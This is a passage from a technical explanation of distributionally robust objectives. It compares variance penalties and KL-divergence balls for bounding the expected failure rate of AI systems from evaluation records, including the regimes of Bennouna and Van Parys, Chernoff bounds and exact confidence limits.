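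In general, if one recorded loss rises by a small amount, the variance-penalised predicted loss changes by that amount times (1 + t)/T. When 1 + t is negative, making an episode worse lowers the predicted loss, because the episode moves closer to the average and the variance falls. A worst case over genuine distributions cannot behave like this, because raising an episode's loss cannot lower the expected loss under any distribution in the ball.

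The problem occurs when a record of mostly bad episodes includes a rare success. At a = 3, one success in 1,000 episodes is enough. A developer testing a system that seldom fails is unlikely to encounter it, but it could arise if the loss also includes a routine penalty that most episodes incur and a few avoid.

### Expanding both KL balls

The KL divergences can be written with the same relative changes t. For a distribution Q that puts probability only on observed outcomes,

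KL(data, Q) = average of [ −log(1 + t) ] = (1/2) × average of t² − (1/3) × average of t³ + …

KL(Q, data) = average of [ (1 + t) × log(1 + t) ] = (1/2) × average of t² − (1/6) × average of t³ + …

The data-first ball also contains distributions that put probability on unobserved outcomes. But if the recorded losses are not all equal, the worst case in the ball puts no probability on such outcomes once the radius r is small enough, so the first expansion applies.

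Both expansions begin with the chi-squared divergence. For small r the cubes are negligible, and each ball gives

average loss + √(2r × variance).

With r = a/T this is the variance-penalised objective.

The cubes determine the first difference between the objectives. Take t = x × (loss − average loss)/standard deviation, where x sets the strength of the tilt, and write κ3 for the third central moment, the average cube of the loss's distance from its mean. A long upper tail makes κ3 positive. The cubic term then lowers the divergence and leaves room for a stronger tilt. Setting the divergence equal to r gives

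x²/2 − c × x³ × κ3/(standard deviation)³ = r,

where c is 1/6 for the candidate-first ball and 1/3 for the data-first ball. Solving for x and multiplying by the standard deviation gives

candidate-first ≈ average loss + √(2r × variance) + r × κ3/(3 × variance)

data-first ≈ average loss + √(2r × variance) + 2r × κ3/(3 × variance).

The best tilt is not exactly linear in the loss, but correcting its shape changes the result only at the next order.

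*Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) proved the candidate-first expansion for a different purpose, which was to study how far a performance measure, such as the waiting time in a queue, could move if the assumed model were slightly wrong. The ball therefore surrounds a fixed model instead of a random record. *Higher-Order Expansion and Bartlett Correctability of Distributionally Robust Optimization* (He and Lam, 2021) centres the ball on data and covers a family of divergences. In its formula, the skewness term depends on the third derivative of the function that defines the divergence. This derivative is zero for the chi-squared divergence, and it is twice as large for the data-first divergence as for the candidate-first one.

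Gotoh, Kim and Lim obtained related expansions with a penalty on divergence instead of a fixed radius. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) cites their paper under the title "Robust empirical optimization is almost the same as mean-variance optimization". *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) generalises the point to any small ball, for which the robust objective trades the average loss against a measure of spread. This measure is the rate at which the worst case grows with the size of the ball, and for the divergences here it is the standard deviation.

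Penalising divergence leads to a penalty on the variance itself, because entropic risk at a fixed α is approximately the average loss plus α/2 times the variance. This is close to Markowitz's original form. The approximation requires α times the severity to be small. In the running example, it gives 0.0015 at α = 1, where the entropic risk is 0.0017, but only 0.006 at α = 10, where the entropic risk is 0.31.

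### The size of the dropped term

For a loss of 0 or L with a share q of failures, κ3 divided by the variance is (1 − 2q) × L, which is close to L when failures are rare. With r = a/T, the variance penalty therefore omits about

(2/3) × L × a/T

from the data-first predicted loss, and half as much from the candidate-first one. At a = 3, T = 1,000 and L = 1, these amounts are 0.002 and 0.001. The table compares them with the exact values.

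| Failures in the record | Variance-penalised | Candidate-first | Data-first | Data-first minus variance-penalised | Difference predicted by the skewness term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | undefined |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 0.0043 | 0.0057 | 0.0023 | 0.0020 |
| 10 | 0.0177 | 0.0186 | 0.0198 | 0.0021 | 0.0020 |
| 100 | 0.1232 | 0.1240 | 0.1248 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |

With a single failure in the record, the skewness term still accounts for most of the difference, even though t is far from small and the worst distribution more than triples the failure's probability. With no failures, the skewness term is undefined because κ3 and the variance are both zero. The difference is then about La/T and comes entirely from outcomes missing from the record.

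The absolute difference hardly changes between one failure and a hundred. The penalty grows roughly with the square root of the number of failures, so the omission becomes a smaller fraction of the penalty as failures increase.

The dropped term is also much smaller than the extra term in Maurer and Pontil's bound, which is about (7/3) × L × a/T. Their bound applies to every distribution of losses between 0 and L, and it combines separate worst cases for the average and the standard deviation. When the loss is either 0 or L, the errors in these two estimates are closely linked, because a record with too few failures understates both. The data-first objective accounts for that link, which is one reason its addition is smaller.

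### Why researchers replace the penalty with a ball

Training a system means minimising the objective over its parameters, which is easiest when the objective is convex, because any local minimum is then a global one. The average loss is convex whenever the loss in each episode is convex in the parameters. Duchi and Namkoong note that adding the standard deviation can make the objective non-convex, and that this has limited the use of the variance penalty.

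They illustrate it with a loss of |θ − X|, where θ is the decision and X is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The standard deviation of this loss is 0.75 at θ = 0, falls to 0.71 at θ = 0.25 and θ = −0.25, and then rises until it levels off at 1.41 once θ is above 2 or below −2. It therefore has two minima, and it is not convex, since a convex function cannot level off after rising. Whether the whole objective also has two minima depends on the weight of the penalty. At a = 3, it has two for a record of ten episodes in which the five values of X occur equally often, but only one for 20 such episodes, because the average loss then dominates.

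The average plus a multiple of the standard deviation is convex in the recorded losses, but it does not always increase when one of them increases. This is why the objective can wrongly prefer system A, and also why it can fail to be convex in the parameters. In the example with |θ − X|, the minimum at zero splits in two when √(2a/T) exceeds 0.62, which is exactly where the smallest loss at θ = 0 would receive a negative probability. Markowitz's portfolio problem stays convex because its losses are linear in the amounts invested, and the standard deviation of a linear loss is always convex.

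A worst case over a ball avoids the problem because the expected loss under each fixed distribution in the ball is convex in the parameters if the loss is, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. Duchi and Namkoong minimise the worst case over the chi-squared ball for this reason. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, uses a data-first ball restricted to the observed outcomes for the same reason, and shows that its predicted loss matches a standard-deviation margin up to a term of order 1/T. The advantage is greatest for models such as linear classifiers. The loss of a neural network is already non-convex in its parameters, so no choice of ball can make the training problem convex.

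### Equal formulas and valid guarantees

The identity with the chi-squared ball shows that two calculations give the same number, but not that the true expected loss lies below it. For a record with no failures, both calculations give zero, which is too low for any system that can fail.

A ball can also give a valid bound without containing the true distribution. Lam's 2016 paper tests this with a seller who orders stock before knowing the demand. With 30 observations, a ball large enough to contain the true distribution about 95% of the time gave intervals that covered the true expected loss in more than 99% of 1,000 repetitions. A smaller ball, which misses the true distribution more often, gave coverage close to the intended 95%. If demand is continuous, a ball restricted to the observed values never contains the true distribution, but the coverage approaches 95% as the data accumulate.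 The smaller ball works because it only has to bound the expected loss, which is a single number, and because the losses here vary enough for the central limit theorem to apply with a few dozen observations.

He and Lam study how far such intervals miss their intended coverage and how a small change in the radius can correct the error. A single correction can work at every confidence level only if the divergence has the same skewness coefficient as the data-first one and meets a matching condition on the next term, which rules out the chi-squared and candidate-first divergences. This is a point in favour of the data-first ball, but the usual theory behind such corrections assumes a smoother distribution than that of a loss that is either 0 or L.

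Finite-sample guarantees for the variance penalty need an extra term. In Maurer and Pontil's bound it is 7a/(3(T − 1)), and in Duchi and Namkoong's guarantee for the system chosen with the chi-squared ball it is a constant times a/T. For a fixed true distribution, this term becomes negligible compared with the penalty as T grows, because the penalty shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. The term is still needed because the guarantee has to hold for every true distribution. However large T is, a system with a failure probability of 1/T has about a 37% chance of a record with no failures, and its variance-penalised predicted loss is then zero.

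## Which objective is optimal at which strength of guarantee

Researchers usually propose an objective first and then prove a guarantee for it, as Maurer and Pontil did for the variance penalty. Van Parys and colleagues instead fixed how often the predicted loss may fall short of the expected loss, then looked for the objective that meets this limit with the smallest margin. For the kind of limit they studied, the data-first objective is optimal. Bennouna and Van Parys extended the question to limits of any strength. As the limit tightens, the best objective changes from the variance penalty to the data-first objective, and then to predicting the worst possible loss. They posted this result in 2021 and published it in *Mathematical Programming* in 2025.

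### Fixing the guarantee first

The guarantee covers a growing record instead of a single one. For each number of episodes T it sets a confidence exponent a_T, so the sequence describes how quickly the allowed probability of disappointment shrinks as data accumulate. The requirement is

probability(expected loss > predicted loss) ≤ e^(-a_T + error)

for every system and every true distribution, where the error divided by a_T must go to zero as T grows. A developer might choose a_T = log T, for example, which allows disappointment with probability 1/T.

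The comparison includes any rule that computes the predicted loss from the number of episodes, T, and the share of each outcome in the record, whether or not it uses a ball of distributions or a penalty. Van Parys and colleagues had considered only rules that ignore T, which give the same predicted loss for the same shares after a thousand episodes as after a million.

Bennouna and Van Parys rank two rules by their margins, the amounts the rules add to the average loss. They hold the shares fixed, at 1% failures for instance, and let T grow. They prefer the first rule if, for all shares in which every possible outcome appears, its margin is no larger than the second's in the limit. Many pairs of rules are not comparable, because each has the smaller margin for some shares. Surprisingly, the theorem shows that each strength of guarantee still has a rule that is at least as good as all the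 others. Under mild conditions, this rule also has the smallest average bias and the smallest average absolute error in the limit.

The ranking applies only to rules whose predicted loss changes smoothly with the share of failures. In a record of 1,000 episodes, that share can be 0.001 or 0.002, but not 0.0015. Without the restriction, a rule's predicted loss could dip sharply between the possible shares. The dip would not change the predicted loss for any record that can occur, but the comparison at fixed shares would count it as a smaller margin. Bennouna and Van Parys exclude such rules by limiting how fast the predicted loss and its slope can change, and these limits must not loosen as T grows.

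Taken literally, this condition excludes the variance penalty itself. For a loss of 0 or 1 with a share q of failures, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), whose slope becomes infinite as q approaches zero. The main argument compares rules only near shares in which every outcome appears, and there the slope is bounded. Limiting the condition to such shares would probably fix the statement, but the condition would then not constrain the rules near a record with no failures.

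### Three strengths of guarantee

The optimal objective depends on whether a_T grows slower than T, in proportion to T, or faster than T. Bennouna and Van Parys call these the subexponential, exponential and superexponential regimes, after how fast e^(-a_T) shrinks.

| Regime | Example of a_T | a at T = 1,000 | a at T = 1,000,000 | Optimal objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subexponential | 3 × √(T/1,000) | 3 | 95 | Variance penalty with a = a_T |
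| Exponential | 0.003 × T | 3 | 3,000 | Data-first with fixed radius 0.003 |
| Superexponential | 3 × (T/1,000)² | 3 | 3,000,000 | Worst possible loss |

In the last row, where a_T grows faster than T, the data have no influence on the predicted loss. A system that fails in 99.9% of episodes still produces a clean record with probability 0.001^T, or about e^(-6.9T). Eventually a_T exceeds 6.9T, and from then on a predicted loss below 0.999 after a clean record violates the guarantee. Applying the same argument to systems that fail even more often pushes the predicted loss up to 1. The argument also works for any other record, because every system that can produce all the outcomes has some exponentially small chance of producing that record.

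### Large deviations and the data-first ball

In the exponential regime, the proof depends on Sanov's theorem from large deviation theory, which studies how fast the probability of an untypical record shrinks as the record grows. Van Parys and colleagues derive the part of the theorem they need by counting.

Let P be the true distribution, and let R be one possible list of outcome shares. Every sequence of T episodes with shares R has the same probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes. The number of such sequences is at most exp(T × entropy of R), where the entropy is minus the sum of share × log(share). Multiplying the two gives at most exp(−T × KL(R, P)). If there are d possible outcomes, there are at most (T + 1)^d possible lists of shares, because each share takes one of T + 1 values. The probability that the record's shares fall in a given set is therefore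 at most

(T + 1)^d × exp(−T × smallest KL(R, P) in the set).

A similar argument gives a lower bound with the same exponential. The factor in front grows only as a power of T, so the exponential determines how fast the probability shrinks.

Suppose a system fails in 1% of episodes, and we want the probability of at most one failure in 1,000 episodes. For a record with one failure, KL(data, P) is 0.0067, so the exponential is about 0.12%. The exact probability is 0.048%, so the exponential has the right order of magnitude. The full bound multiplies the exponential by about a million, which makes the bound useless at this T.

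The data-first objective meets the guarantee for the same reason as when the loss is either 0 or L. Disappointment requires KL(data, P) to exceed r, which happens with probability about e^(-rT).

Suppose that another continuous rule predicts less than the data-first objective for some shares R. Let Q be the worst distribution in the data-first ball around R. Moving Q slightly towards R gives a distribution Q' whose divergence from R is less than r, but whose expected loss is still above the other rule's prediction. Since that rule is continuous, its prediction is also too low for all records with shares close to R. If Q' is the true distribution, such records occur with a probability of roughly exp(−T × KL(R, Q')), which shrinks more slowly than e^(-rT), so the rule violates the guarantee. This extends the earlier argument about clean records to every possible record.

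Van Parys and colleagues derived the ball in their proof without assuming anything about the form of the optimal rule.

The variance penalty with the same fixed radius fails in this regime. Suppose r = 0.003, T = 10,000 and the system's failure probability is 0.005. The guarantee allows disappointment with probability e^(-30), or about one in ten trillion. The variance-penalised objective disappoints, by predicting a loss below 0.005, whenever the record has 17 failures or fewer, which happens about six times in 100 million. The data-first objective disappoints only when the record has six failures or fewer, which happens about once in 200 trillion.

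### Moderate deviations and the variance penalty

If a_T grows more slowly than T, the guarantee has to cover only smaller errors in the record. The errors that matter have a size of about √(a_T/T). They are larger than the ordinary sampling error of 1/√T, because a_T grows without limit, but they still shrink to zero. Write the difference between each outcome's share and its true probability as √(a_T/T) × Δ. The moderate deviation principle gives the probability of such a record as roughly

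exp( −a_T × half the sum over outcomes of Δ²/probability ).

The sum is the quadratic part of the KL divergence, the same quantity that defines the chi-squared ball. The cubic part, which makes the two KL balls differ from the variance penalty, adds about a_T × √(a_T/T) to the exponent, and this becomes negligible compared with a_T as T grows.

On this scale, the average loss falls short of the expected loss by √(2a_T × variance/T) with a probability of about e^(-a_T). Bennouna and Van Parys prove that every smooth rule that meets the guarantee must have a margin of at least this size in the limit. A rule whose margin is smaller by a fixed percentage underestimates the expected loss on records whose average loss falls short by almost √(2a_T × variance/T), and such records occur with a probability greater than e^(-a_T). The variance penalty adds exactly the minimum margin.

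The extra smoothness condition on the slope is needed only for this proof. In the other two regimes, a better rule would have to beat the optimal one by an amount that does not shrink with T, and continuity is enough to extend that gap to nearby records. Here the gap shrinks as √(a_T/T), so the proof must also bound how fast the rule changes.

The theorem does not show that the variance penalty is better than a KL ball whose radius shrinks as a_T/T, because the optimal rule is unique only up to differences that vanish relative to the margin. When every outcome appears in the data, both KL objectives have the same leading term as the variance penalty, so all three tie. They differ when the record contains no failures, but the theorem's ranking excludes such records because they lack a possible outcome. The ranking of Van Parys and colleagues includes them, so their result in the exponential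 regime covers them too.

Extra confidence also increases the data-first margin by a larger factor when the record is clean than when it contains every outcome. Van Parys and colleagues note that, for a small radius r and a record that contains every outcome, the margin grows with the square root of r. Raising a from 3 to 13.8 then roughly doubles the margin. With 100 failures in 1,000 episodes, for example, the variance penalty rises from 0.023 to 0.050. For a clean record the margin is almost proportional to r, so the same change raises it by a factor of 4.6, from 0.0030 to 0.0137.

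### Confidence instead of accuracy

In the exponential regime, the radius stays the same however many episodes the developer collects. With r = 0.003, a clean record of 1,000 episodes gives a predicted loss of 0.0030 at 95% confidence. A clean record of a million episodes raises the confidence to 1 − e^(-3000) but leaves the predicted loss at 0.0030. If a were instead fixed at 3, the radius for a million episodes would be 0.000003, and the predicted loss would be a thousand times smaller.

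Failures in the record do not change this. In the running example, where the true failure probability is 0.001, the share of failures settles at 0.001 as the record grows, and the data-first predicted loss with r = 0.003 settles at 0.0057, nearly six times the expected loss. Because it does not converge to the expected loss, statisticians would call it an inconsistent estimate. In the table's subexponential example, a million episodes with 1,000 failures give a variance-penalised predicted loss of 0.0014, and its gap from the expected loss continues to shrink as the record grows.

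Van Parys and colleagues had left open whether the inconsistency arose because they considered only rules that ignore T. Bennouna and Van Parys removed this restriction and found that the inconsistency remained. No rule can both meet an exponential guarantee and converge to the truth, because a system with a higher failure probability can always produce the same shares, with a probability that shrinks at a fixed exponential rate as T grows. If that rate is slower than r, the predicted loss has to cover that system at every T.

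When the guarantee lets the probability of disappointment shrink more slowly than exponentially, an optimal rule must be consistent. If a rule keeps a fixed gap above the expected loss, its probability of disappointment shrinks exponentially, which is faster than necessary. Bennouna and Van Parys subtract a small, smooth bump from such a rule and show that the modified rule still meets the guarantee with a smaller margin, so the original was not optimal.

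A shrinking radius also restores consistency for the data-first objective. Li, Sutter and Kuhn (2021) prove this in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* for episodes that form a Markov chain, where the probabilities for each outcome depend on the previous one. They count consecutive pairs of outcomes instead of single outcomes, and their divergence compares the transition probabilities, again measured from the data. If the radius goes to zero but is never smaller than d/T, where d is the number of possible outcomes, the predicted loss converges to the true expected loss. With a fixed radius, their objective has the same exponential guarantee as the one for independent episodes. But the worst case is harder to compute, because the ball is no longer convex and the search involves about d² probabilities.

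### From predicting a loss to choosing a system

The results so far concern the predicted loss of a given system. A developer who picks the system with the lowest predicted loss needs a guarantee only for that one. Bennouna and Van Parys show that this weaker requirement does not permit a smaller margin at the chosen system, even if predictions for the other systems are allowed to get worse, and that the same three objectives remain optimal.

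The guarantee still holds after the developer picks a system because, if the true distribution is in the ball, the predicted loss is at least the expected loss for every system at once. This argument does not require limiting the complexity of the set of candidates, which is how learning theory usually makes a bound hold for all of them. The result also covers selection methods that don't minimise any predicted loss, as long as they come with an upper estimate for the chosen system that meets the guarantee.

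Applying this to a list of candidate AI systems raises three difficulties. The first is that the framework assumes the record shows what every candidate would have lost in every episode. This is realistic if all candidates answer the same prompts and each response depends only on the prompt. If each candidate has its own random record, each outcome has to list every candidate's result, so ten systems that can each pass or fail have 1,024 possible joint outcomes.

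Another difficulty is that the theorem omits an error term in the exponent because it is negligible if a_T grows without limit. The term matters at a = 3, since choosing among ten candidates can multiply the probability of disappointment by ten, which adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the exponent.

The last difficulty affects only the variance penalty. The proof that this penalty is optimal for choosing a candidate assumes that, under every full-support distribution (one that gives every outcome a positive probability), exactly one candidate has the lowest expected loss. This can hold when the choice is continuous, such as a threshold or a model parameter, and Bennouna and Van Parys give strictly convex losses as an example. It rarely holds for a finite list. If system A is best under one distribution and system B under another, gradually changing the first distribution into the second must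 at some point produce a tie for the lowest expected loss. The assumption therefore holds for a finite list only if the same candidate is best under every such distribution, and then the developer does not need data to choose it.

### A single record belongs to no regime

A developer has one record, with one T and one a. That pair of numbers does not determine the regime, because the regimes describe how a_T would grow with T. All three sequences in the table pass through a = 3 at T = 1,000. For a record of that size with no failures, the corresponding optimal objectives predict losses of 0, 0.0030 and 1. With ten failures, they predict 0.0177, 0.0198 and 1. The developer's choice of sequence determines which objective is optimal, but that choice concerns records the developer will never collect.

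The moderate deviation argument for the variance penalty needs the relative error in each outcome's share to be small, not just the absolute error. For a failure of probability p, the relative error is about √(a/(pT)), so the expected number of failures, pT, has to be large compared with a. A small a/T is therefore not enough to justify the variance penalty, even though a/T goes to zero in the subexponential regime and stays constant in the exponential one. In the running example, with a = 3 and T = 1,000, a/T is 0.003 but pT is only 1.

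The same condition reveals a gap in the guarantee for the variance penalty. The theorem fixes a true distribution first and then lets T grow, and the length of record it needs depends on the failure probability. With a_T = log T, the allowed probability of disappointment is 1/T. The probability of a record with no failures exceeds this limit until T reaches about 9,100 for a system that fails once in 1,000 episodes, and about 16.6 million for one that fails once in a million. Every system with a positive failure probability eventually meets the limit, but no single T is large enough for all of them. A developer who does not know the failure probability therefore cannot tell whether the record is long enough.

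The data-first objective with radius a/T does not have this problem when the loss is either 0 or L, because its Chernoff bound holds for every failure probability and every T.

### Fixed confidence

A developer who always wants 95% confidence is outside all three regimes, because a_T must grow without limit even in the slowest one. Older work covers this case. In *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) choose the radius of a ball around the data so that the probability of disappointment approaches exactly the allowed level, rather than just staying below it. Their result holds for a broad family of divergences and some forms of dependence between episodes. Lam obtains the same kind of result for a data-first ball restricted to observed outcomes.

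At a one-sided level of 95%, the method of Duchi and colleagues gives a margin of about 1.645 × standard deviation/√T, as for a normal distribution. The variance penalty at a = 3 replaces 1.645 with √(2a), or 2.45, which makes the margin almost 50% larger than necessary. A normally distributed average falls that far below its mean only 0.7% of the time. At an error probability of one in a million, the variance penalty uses 5.25 and the normal value is 4.75, a difference of 11%. The excess disappears only in the limit as a_T grows, so the formula √(2a_T × variance/T) is optimal only with a growing a_T.

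Bennouna and Van Parys point out that a developer could try to strengthen the fixed-confidence method by putting the shrinking probability e^(-a_T) into its formula for the radius. In the subexponential regime, this gives the variance penalty again. In the exponential regime, it gives a chi-squared ball of fixed radius, but a KL ball is better there.

The fixed-confidence methods do not help with clean records either, because their balls contain only reweightings of observed outcomes.

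### Finite-sample versions and their cost

Bennouna and Van Parys point out that finite-sample guarantees exist for each of the three objectives, in reply to the possible objection that their own guarantees hold only for large samples. They add that, by their theorem, neither a more careful proof nor a better objective can improve these finite-sample guarantees in large samples.

The variance penalty's finite-sample guarantee holds only when the formula includes an extra term, 14a/(3T) times the largest absolute loss, which is twice the extra term in Maurer and Pontil's bound. The guarantee allows disappointment with probability 2e^(-a). At a = 3, T = 1,000 and a largest loss of 1, the extra term is 0.014, and after a clean record it makes up the whole predicted loss. The asymptotic theorem treats this term as negligible, so the optimality result applies to the penalty without it.

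For the data-first objective, Van Parys and colleagues keep the formula and accept a weaker probability. The chance of disappointment is at most

(T + 1)^d × e^(-rT)

for every system, every true distribution and every T, and the same bound covers the system that the developer chooses. To bring it down to e^(-a), the radius has to rise from a/T to (a + d × log(T + 1))/T. The table shows the effect on the predicted loss after a clean record, with a = 3 and L = 1.

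| Possible outcomes | T = 1,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 0 or 1, Chernoff bound | 0.0030 | 0.0000030 |
| 2, general bound | 0.0167 | 0.000031 |
| 5, general bound | 0.037 | 0.000072 |
| 20, general bound | 0.13 | 0.00028 |
| 100, general bound | 0.50 | 0.0014 |

When judging a single system, the developer can merge outcomes that have the same loss, so d is the number of distinct severity levels. A five-point scale then raises the predicted loss after 1,000 clean episodes about twelvefold.

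The factor is harmless in the regime for which Van Parys and colleagues designed it. With r = 0.003 and a million episodes, rT is 3,000, and the factor for two outcomes reduces this by only 28. When a is fixed at 3, the factor dominates the radius however large T becomes, because log(T + 1) keeps growing.

Much of this excess comes from the proof, which requires the ball to contain the true distribution. Lam's experiment showed that a valid bound needs less than this. With 20 possible outcomes, a region that contains the true distribution 95% of the time needs a radius 7.8 times that of the ball Lam uses to bound one expected loss. However, the large-sample theory behind the smaller ball does not apply to a record with no failures. For two outcomes, the Chernoff bound removes the factor (first row of the table).

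Bennouna and Van Parys describe their assumption that the list of outcomes is finite as perhaps their most restrictive. They expect at least part of the theorem to extend to continuous losses, but do not claim that this would be straightforward, especially for the variance penalty. Their other assumption, that episodes are independent, is easier to relax. The proofs use independence only to obtain the large and moderate deviation principles, so with some effort they should carry over to any process whose outcome shares satisfy the same principles.

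## How many observed failures the variance penalty needs

When failures are rare, whether the variance penalty is safe depends on the number of failures in the record, and the length of the record hardly matters. Suppose T episodes contain k failures of severity 1, with k much smaller than T. Multiplied by T, the variance-penalised predicted loss is very nearly

k + √(2ak),

which does not contain T. This is the largest number of failures per T episodes, on average, that the prediction allows for. With five failures and a = 3 it is 10.5, whether the record has a thousand episodes or a million. The longer record gives a predicted loss a thousand times smaller, but both KL objectives shrink by the same factor, so the objectives still disagree by the same percentage.

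### The exact limit for yes/no failures

For a failure that either happens or does not, we can judge the objectives against the exact confidence limit that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. After k failures in T episodes, the one-sided upper limit is the failure probability at which the probability of k or fewer failures is exactly e^(-a).

No rule that meets the guarantee can go below this limit, provided that its prediction never falls when the record contains more failures. Suppose a rule's prediction for some k failures were below the limit. If a system's true failure probability lay between the two, the rule would underestimate it on every record with k or fewer failures, and such records occur with probability above e^(-a).

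With no failures, the condition is (1 − p)^T = e^(-a), which gives

p = 1 − e^(-a/T), or about a/T.

At 95% confidence a is about 3, so the limit is about 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The data-first objective with radius a/T gives exactly this value for a clean record. Its guarantee for every other record rests on Chernoff's bound, which takes only a few lines to prove. Let K be the random number of failures in T episodes. For any λ above zero, exp(λ(k − K)) is at least 1 whenever K is at most k, and it is never negative. Therefore

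probability(K ≤ k) ≤ expected value of exp(λ(k − K)) = exp(λk) × (1 − p + p × e^(-λ))^T,

where the last step uses the independence of the episodes. If k/T is below p, the best choice of λ turns the right-hand side into exp(−T × KL(k/T, p)).

With a radius of a/T, the data-first objective's probability of disappointment is at most e^(-a) for every T and every p. This bound needs no factor such as (T + 1)^d because a single threshold on the number of failures covers all the disappointing records.

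The table sets the earlier predictions for T = 1,000 and a = 3 beside the exact limit.

| Failures in the record | Variance-penalised | Candidate-first | Data-first | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 0.0043 | 0.0057 | 0.0047 |
| 10 | 0.0177 | 0.0186 | 0.0198 | 0.0169 |
| 100 | 0.1232 | 0.1240 | 0.1248 | 0.1170 |

Once the record contains a failure, the data-first prediction is higher than it needs to be, because Chernoff's bound overstates the probability of a low count. The theorem that the data-first objective is optimal in the exponential regime still holds, because it compares margins as the record length tends to infinity, where the data-first prediction and the exact limit coincide. For a single yes/no failure and a finite record, the exact limit is the better choice. The data-first objective is useful because it extends to graded losses.

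### Where the penalty becomes valid

In the running example, the variance-penalised objective disappoints on the 37% of records that are clean, but a = 3 allows disappointment on only 5% of records. The data-first objective never disappoints for this system, because its lowest possible prediction, 0.0030, is above the expected loss of 0.001.

The penalty is also too small for records with one to five failures. At a = 3, the penalised prediction after one failure corresponds to 3.4 expected failures. A system that averages slightly more than this will disappoint if its record has no failures or one, which happens about 14% of the time. The chance is 9% for a system just above the prediction for two failures, 7% for three, 6% for four and 5.1% for five. At six failures, the penalised prediction is 12.00 expected failures and the exact limit is 11.85, so the penalty is large enough, and it remains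 so for all higher counts.

The number of observed failures at which this changeover happens rises steeply with the confidence level. The table gives the smallest number at which each prediction reaches the exact limit. The figures use the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of failures when each episode has a very small chance of failing.

| Allowed probability of disappointment | a | Variance-penalised | Candidate-first |
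|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 43 | 13 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 283 | 73 |

The data-first objective needs no observed failures at any confidence level. For a system that fails once in a million episodes, observing 283 failures would take 283 million episodes on average.

The steep growth comes from the skewness that the variance penalty ignores. For a system whose true failure probability equals the penalised prediction, the exponent in Chernoff's bound is not a but approximately

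a − (2a)^(3/2) / (3√k).

The penalty can tolerate some shortfall because Chernoff's bound is conservative. A normally distributed average falls at least √(2a) standard deviations below its mean with a probability about 7 times smaller than e^(-a) at a = 3, and 14 times smaller at a = 13.8. These factors allow for shortfalls in the exponent of about 1.9 and 2.6. This allowance grows slowly with a, but the shortfall grows as a^(3/2)/√k, so k must grow almost as fast as a^3 to keep the shortfall within the allowance. From a = 6.9 to a = 13.8, the required k rises by a factor of 6.6, compared with 8 if it grew exactly as a^3.

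This condition is stricter than the one behind the optimality theorem, which requires only that the number of failures be large compared with a. The theorem holds despite an error in the exponent that is small relative to a, but a developer who has promised a particular probability cannot accept that error. With 100 failures and a = 13.8, the number of failures is more than seven times a, yet a system just above the penalised prediction still disappoints with a probability of about 3.7 in a million, nearly four times the allowed level.

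A developer can safely look at the record before choosing a formula. Using the exact limit below the changeover and the variance penalty above it meets the guarantee, because the resulting prediction is never below the exact limit. But for a yes/no failure, this has no advantage over always using the exact limit, since the penalty is larger than the exact limit above the changeover.

### Repairing the penalty

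Maurer and Pontil's correction makes the variance penalty valid at every T, but at the 5% level it adds the equivalent of 8.6 failures to the prediction, however long the record is. For a record with no failures, the prediction is therefore nearly three times the exact limit. With ten failures in 1,000 episodes, the corrected prediction is 0.0272 and the exact limit is 0.0169. With a hundred failures, the corrected prediction is 0.1344 and the exact limit is 0.1170.

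Most of this is unnecessary for a yes/no failure, for which an extra term of a/T is enough. In units of expected failures, the data-first prediction is approximately the number m above k that solves

m − k − k × log(m/k) = a.

Try m = k + √(2ak) + a, which is the variance penalty plus the extra term, and write y for √(2a/k). Then m/k equals 1 + y + y²/2, which is less than e^y, so log(m/k) is less than y. Since k × y equals √(2ak), the left-hand side is more than a. The repaired prediction is therefore above the data-first one, and it inherits the guarantee. For records of 1,000 episodes with zero, one and ten failures, it gives 0.0030, 0.0064 and 0.0207, only slightly more than the data-first objective. (The argument holds exactly at every T if the square root of the share of failures replaces the standard deviation, which makes almost no difference when failures are rare.)

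### Graded losses

Many failures vary in severity, and Chernoff's bound for yes/no failures does not directly cover them. Research on multi-armed bandits, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, provides a guarantee for any loss between 0 and 1. Many bandit algorithms compute an upper limit on each option's average payoff and pick the option with the highest limit, so the limits must hold even when an option has been tried only a few times.

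Cappé, Garivier and colleagues (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation*, use the data-first ball for this purpose. Following earlier work by Honda and Takemura, they add the largest possible value to the list of observed outcomes, so that a record of zeros does not give a limit of zero. They prove that the resulting limit falls at or below the true average with probability at most

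e × (T + 2) × e^(-rT),

where e is 2.718. The result covers continuous distributions as well as finite lists of outcomes.

To bring this probability down to e^(-a), the radius has to be (a + 1 + log(T + 2))/T instead of a/T. At a = 3, the predicted loss after 1,000 clean episodes is 0.0109, or 3.6 times the exact limit for a yes/no failure. The ratio rises to 5.9 after a million clean episodes. The predicted loss is still lower than under the general bound of Van Parys and colleagues, which grows with the number of severity levels. A smaller increase in the radius may be enough. Cappé and colleagues call the factor of T questionable, since simulations and the yes/no case suggest that it is not always necessary.

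Another method avoids the factor altogether. For any loss x between 0 and 1 and any number λ,

exp(λx) ≤ 1 − x + x × exp(λ),

because the exponential curve lies below the straight line joining its values at 0 and 1. The expected value of exp(λ × loss) is therefore no larger for a graded loss than for a yes/no loss with the same mean. The proof of Chernoff's bound uses nothing else about the distribution, so the bound also holds for the average of graded losses. A developer can thus put the average loss into the data-first formula as if it were a share of failures. At a = 3, the predicted loss after 1,000 clean episodes is 0.0030 again, and the guarantee holds at every T.

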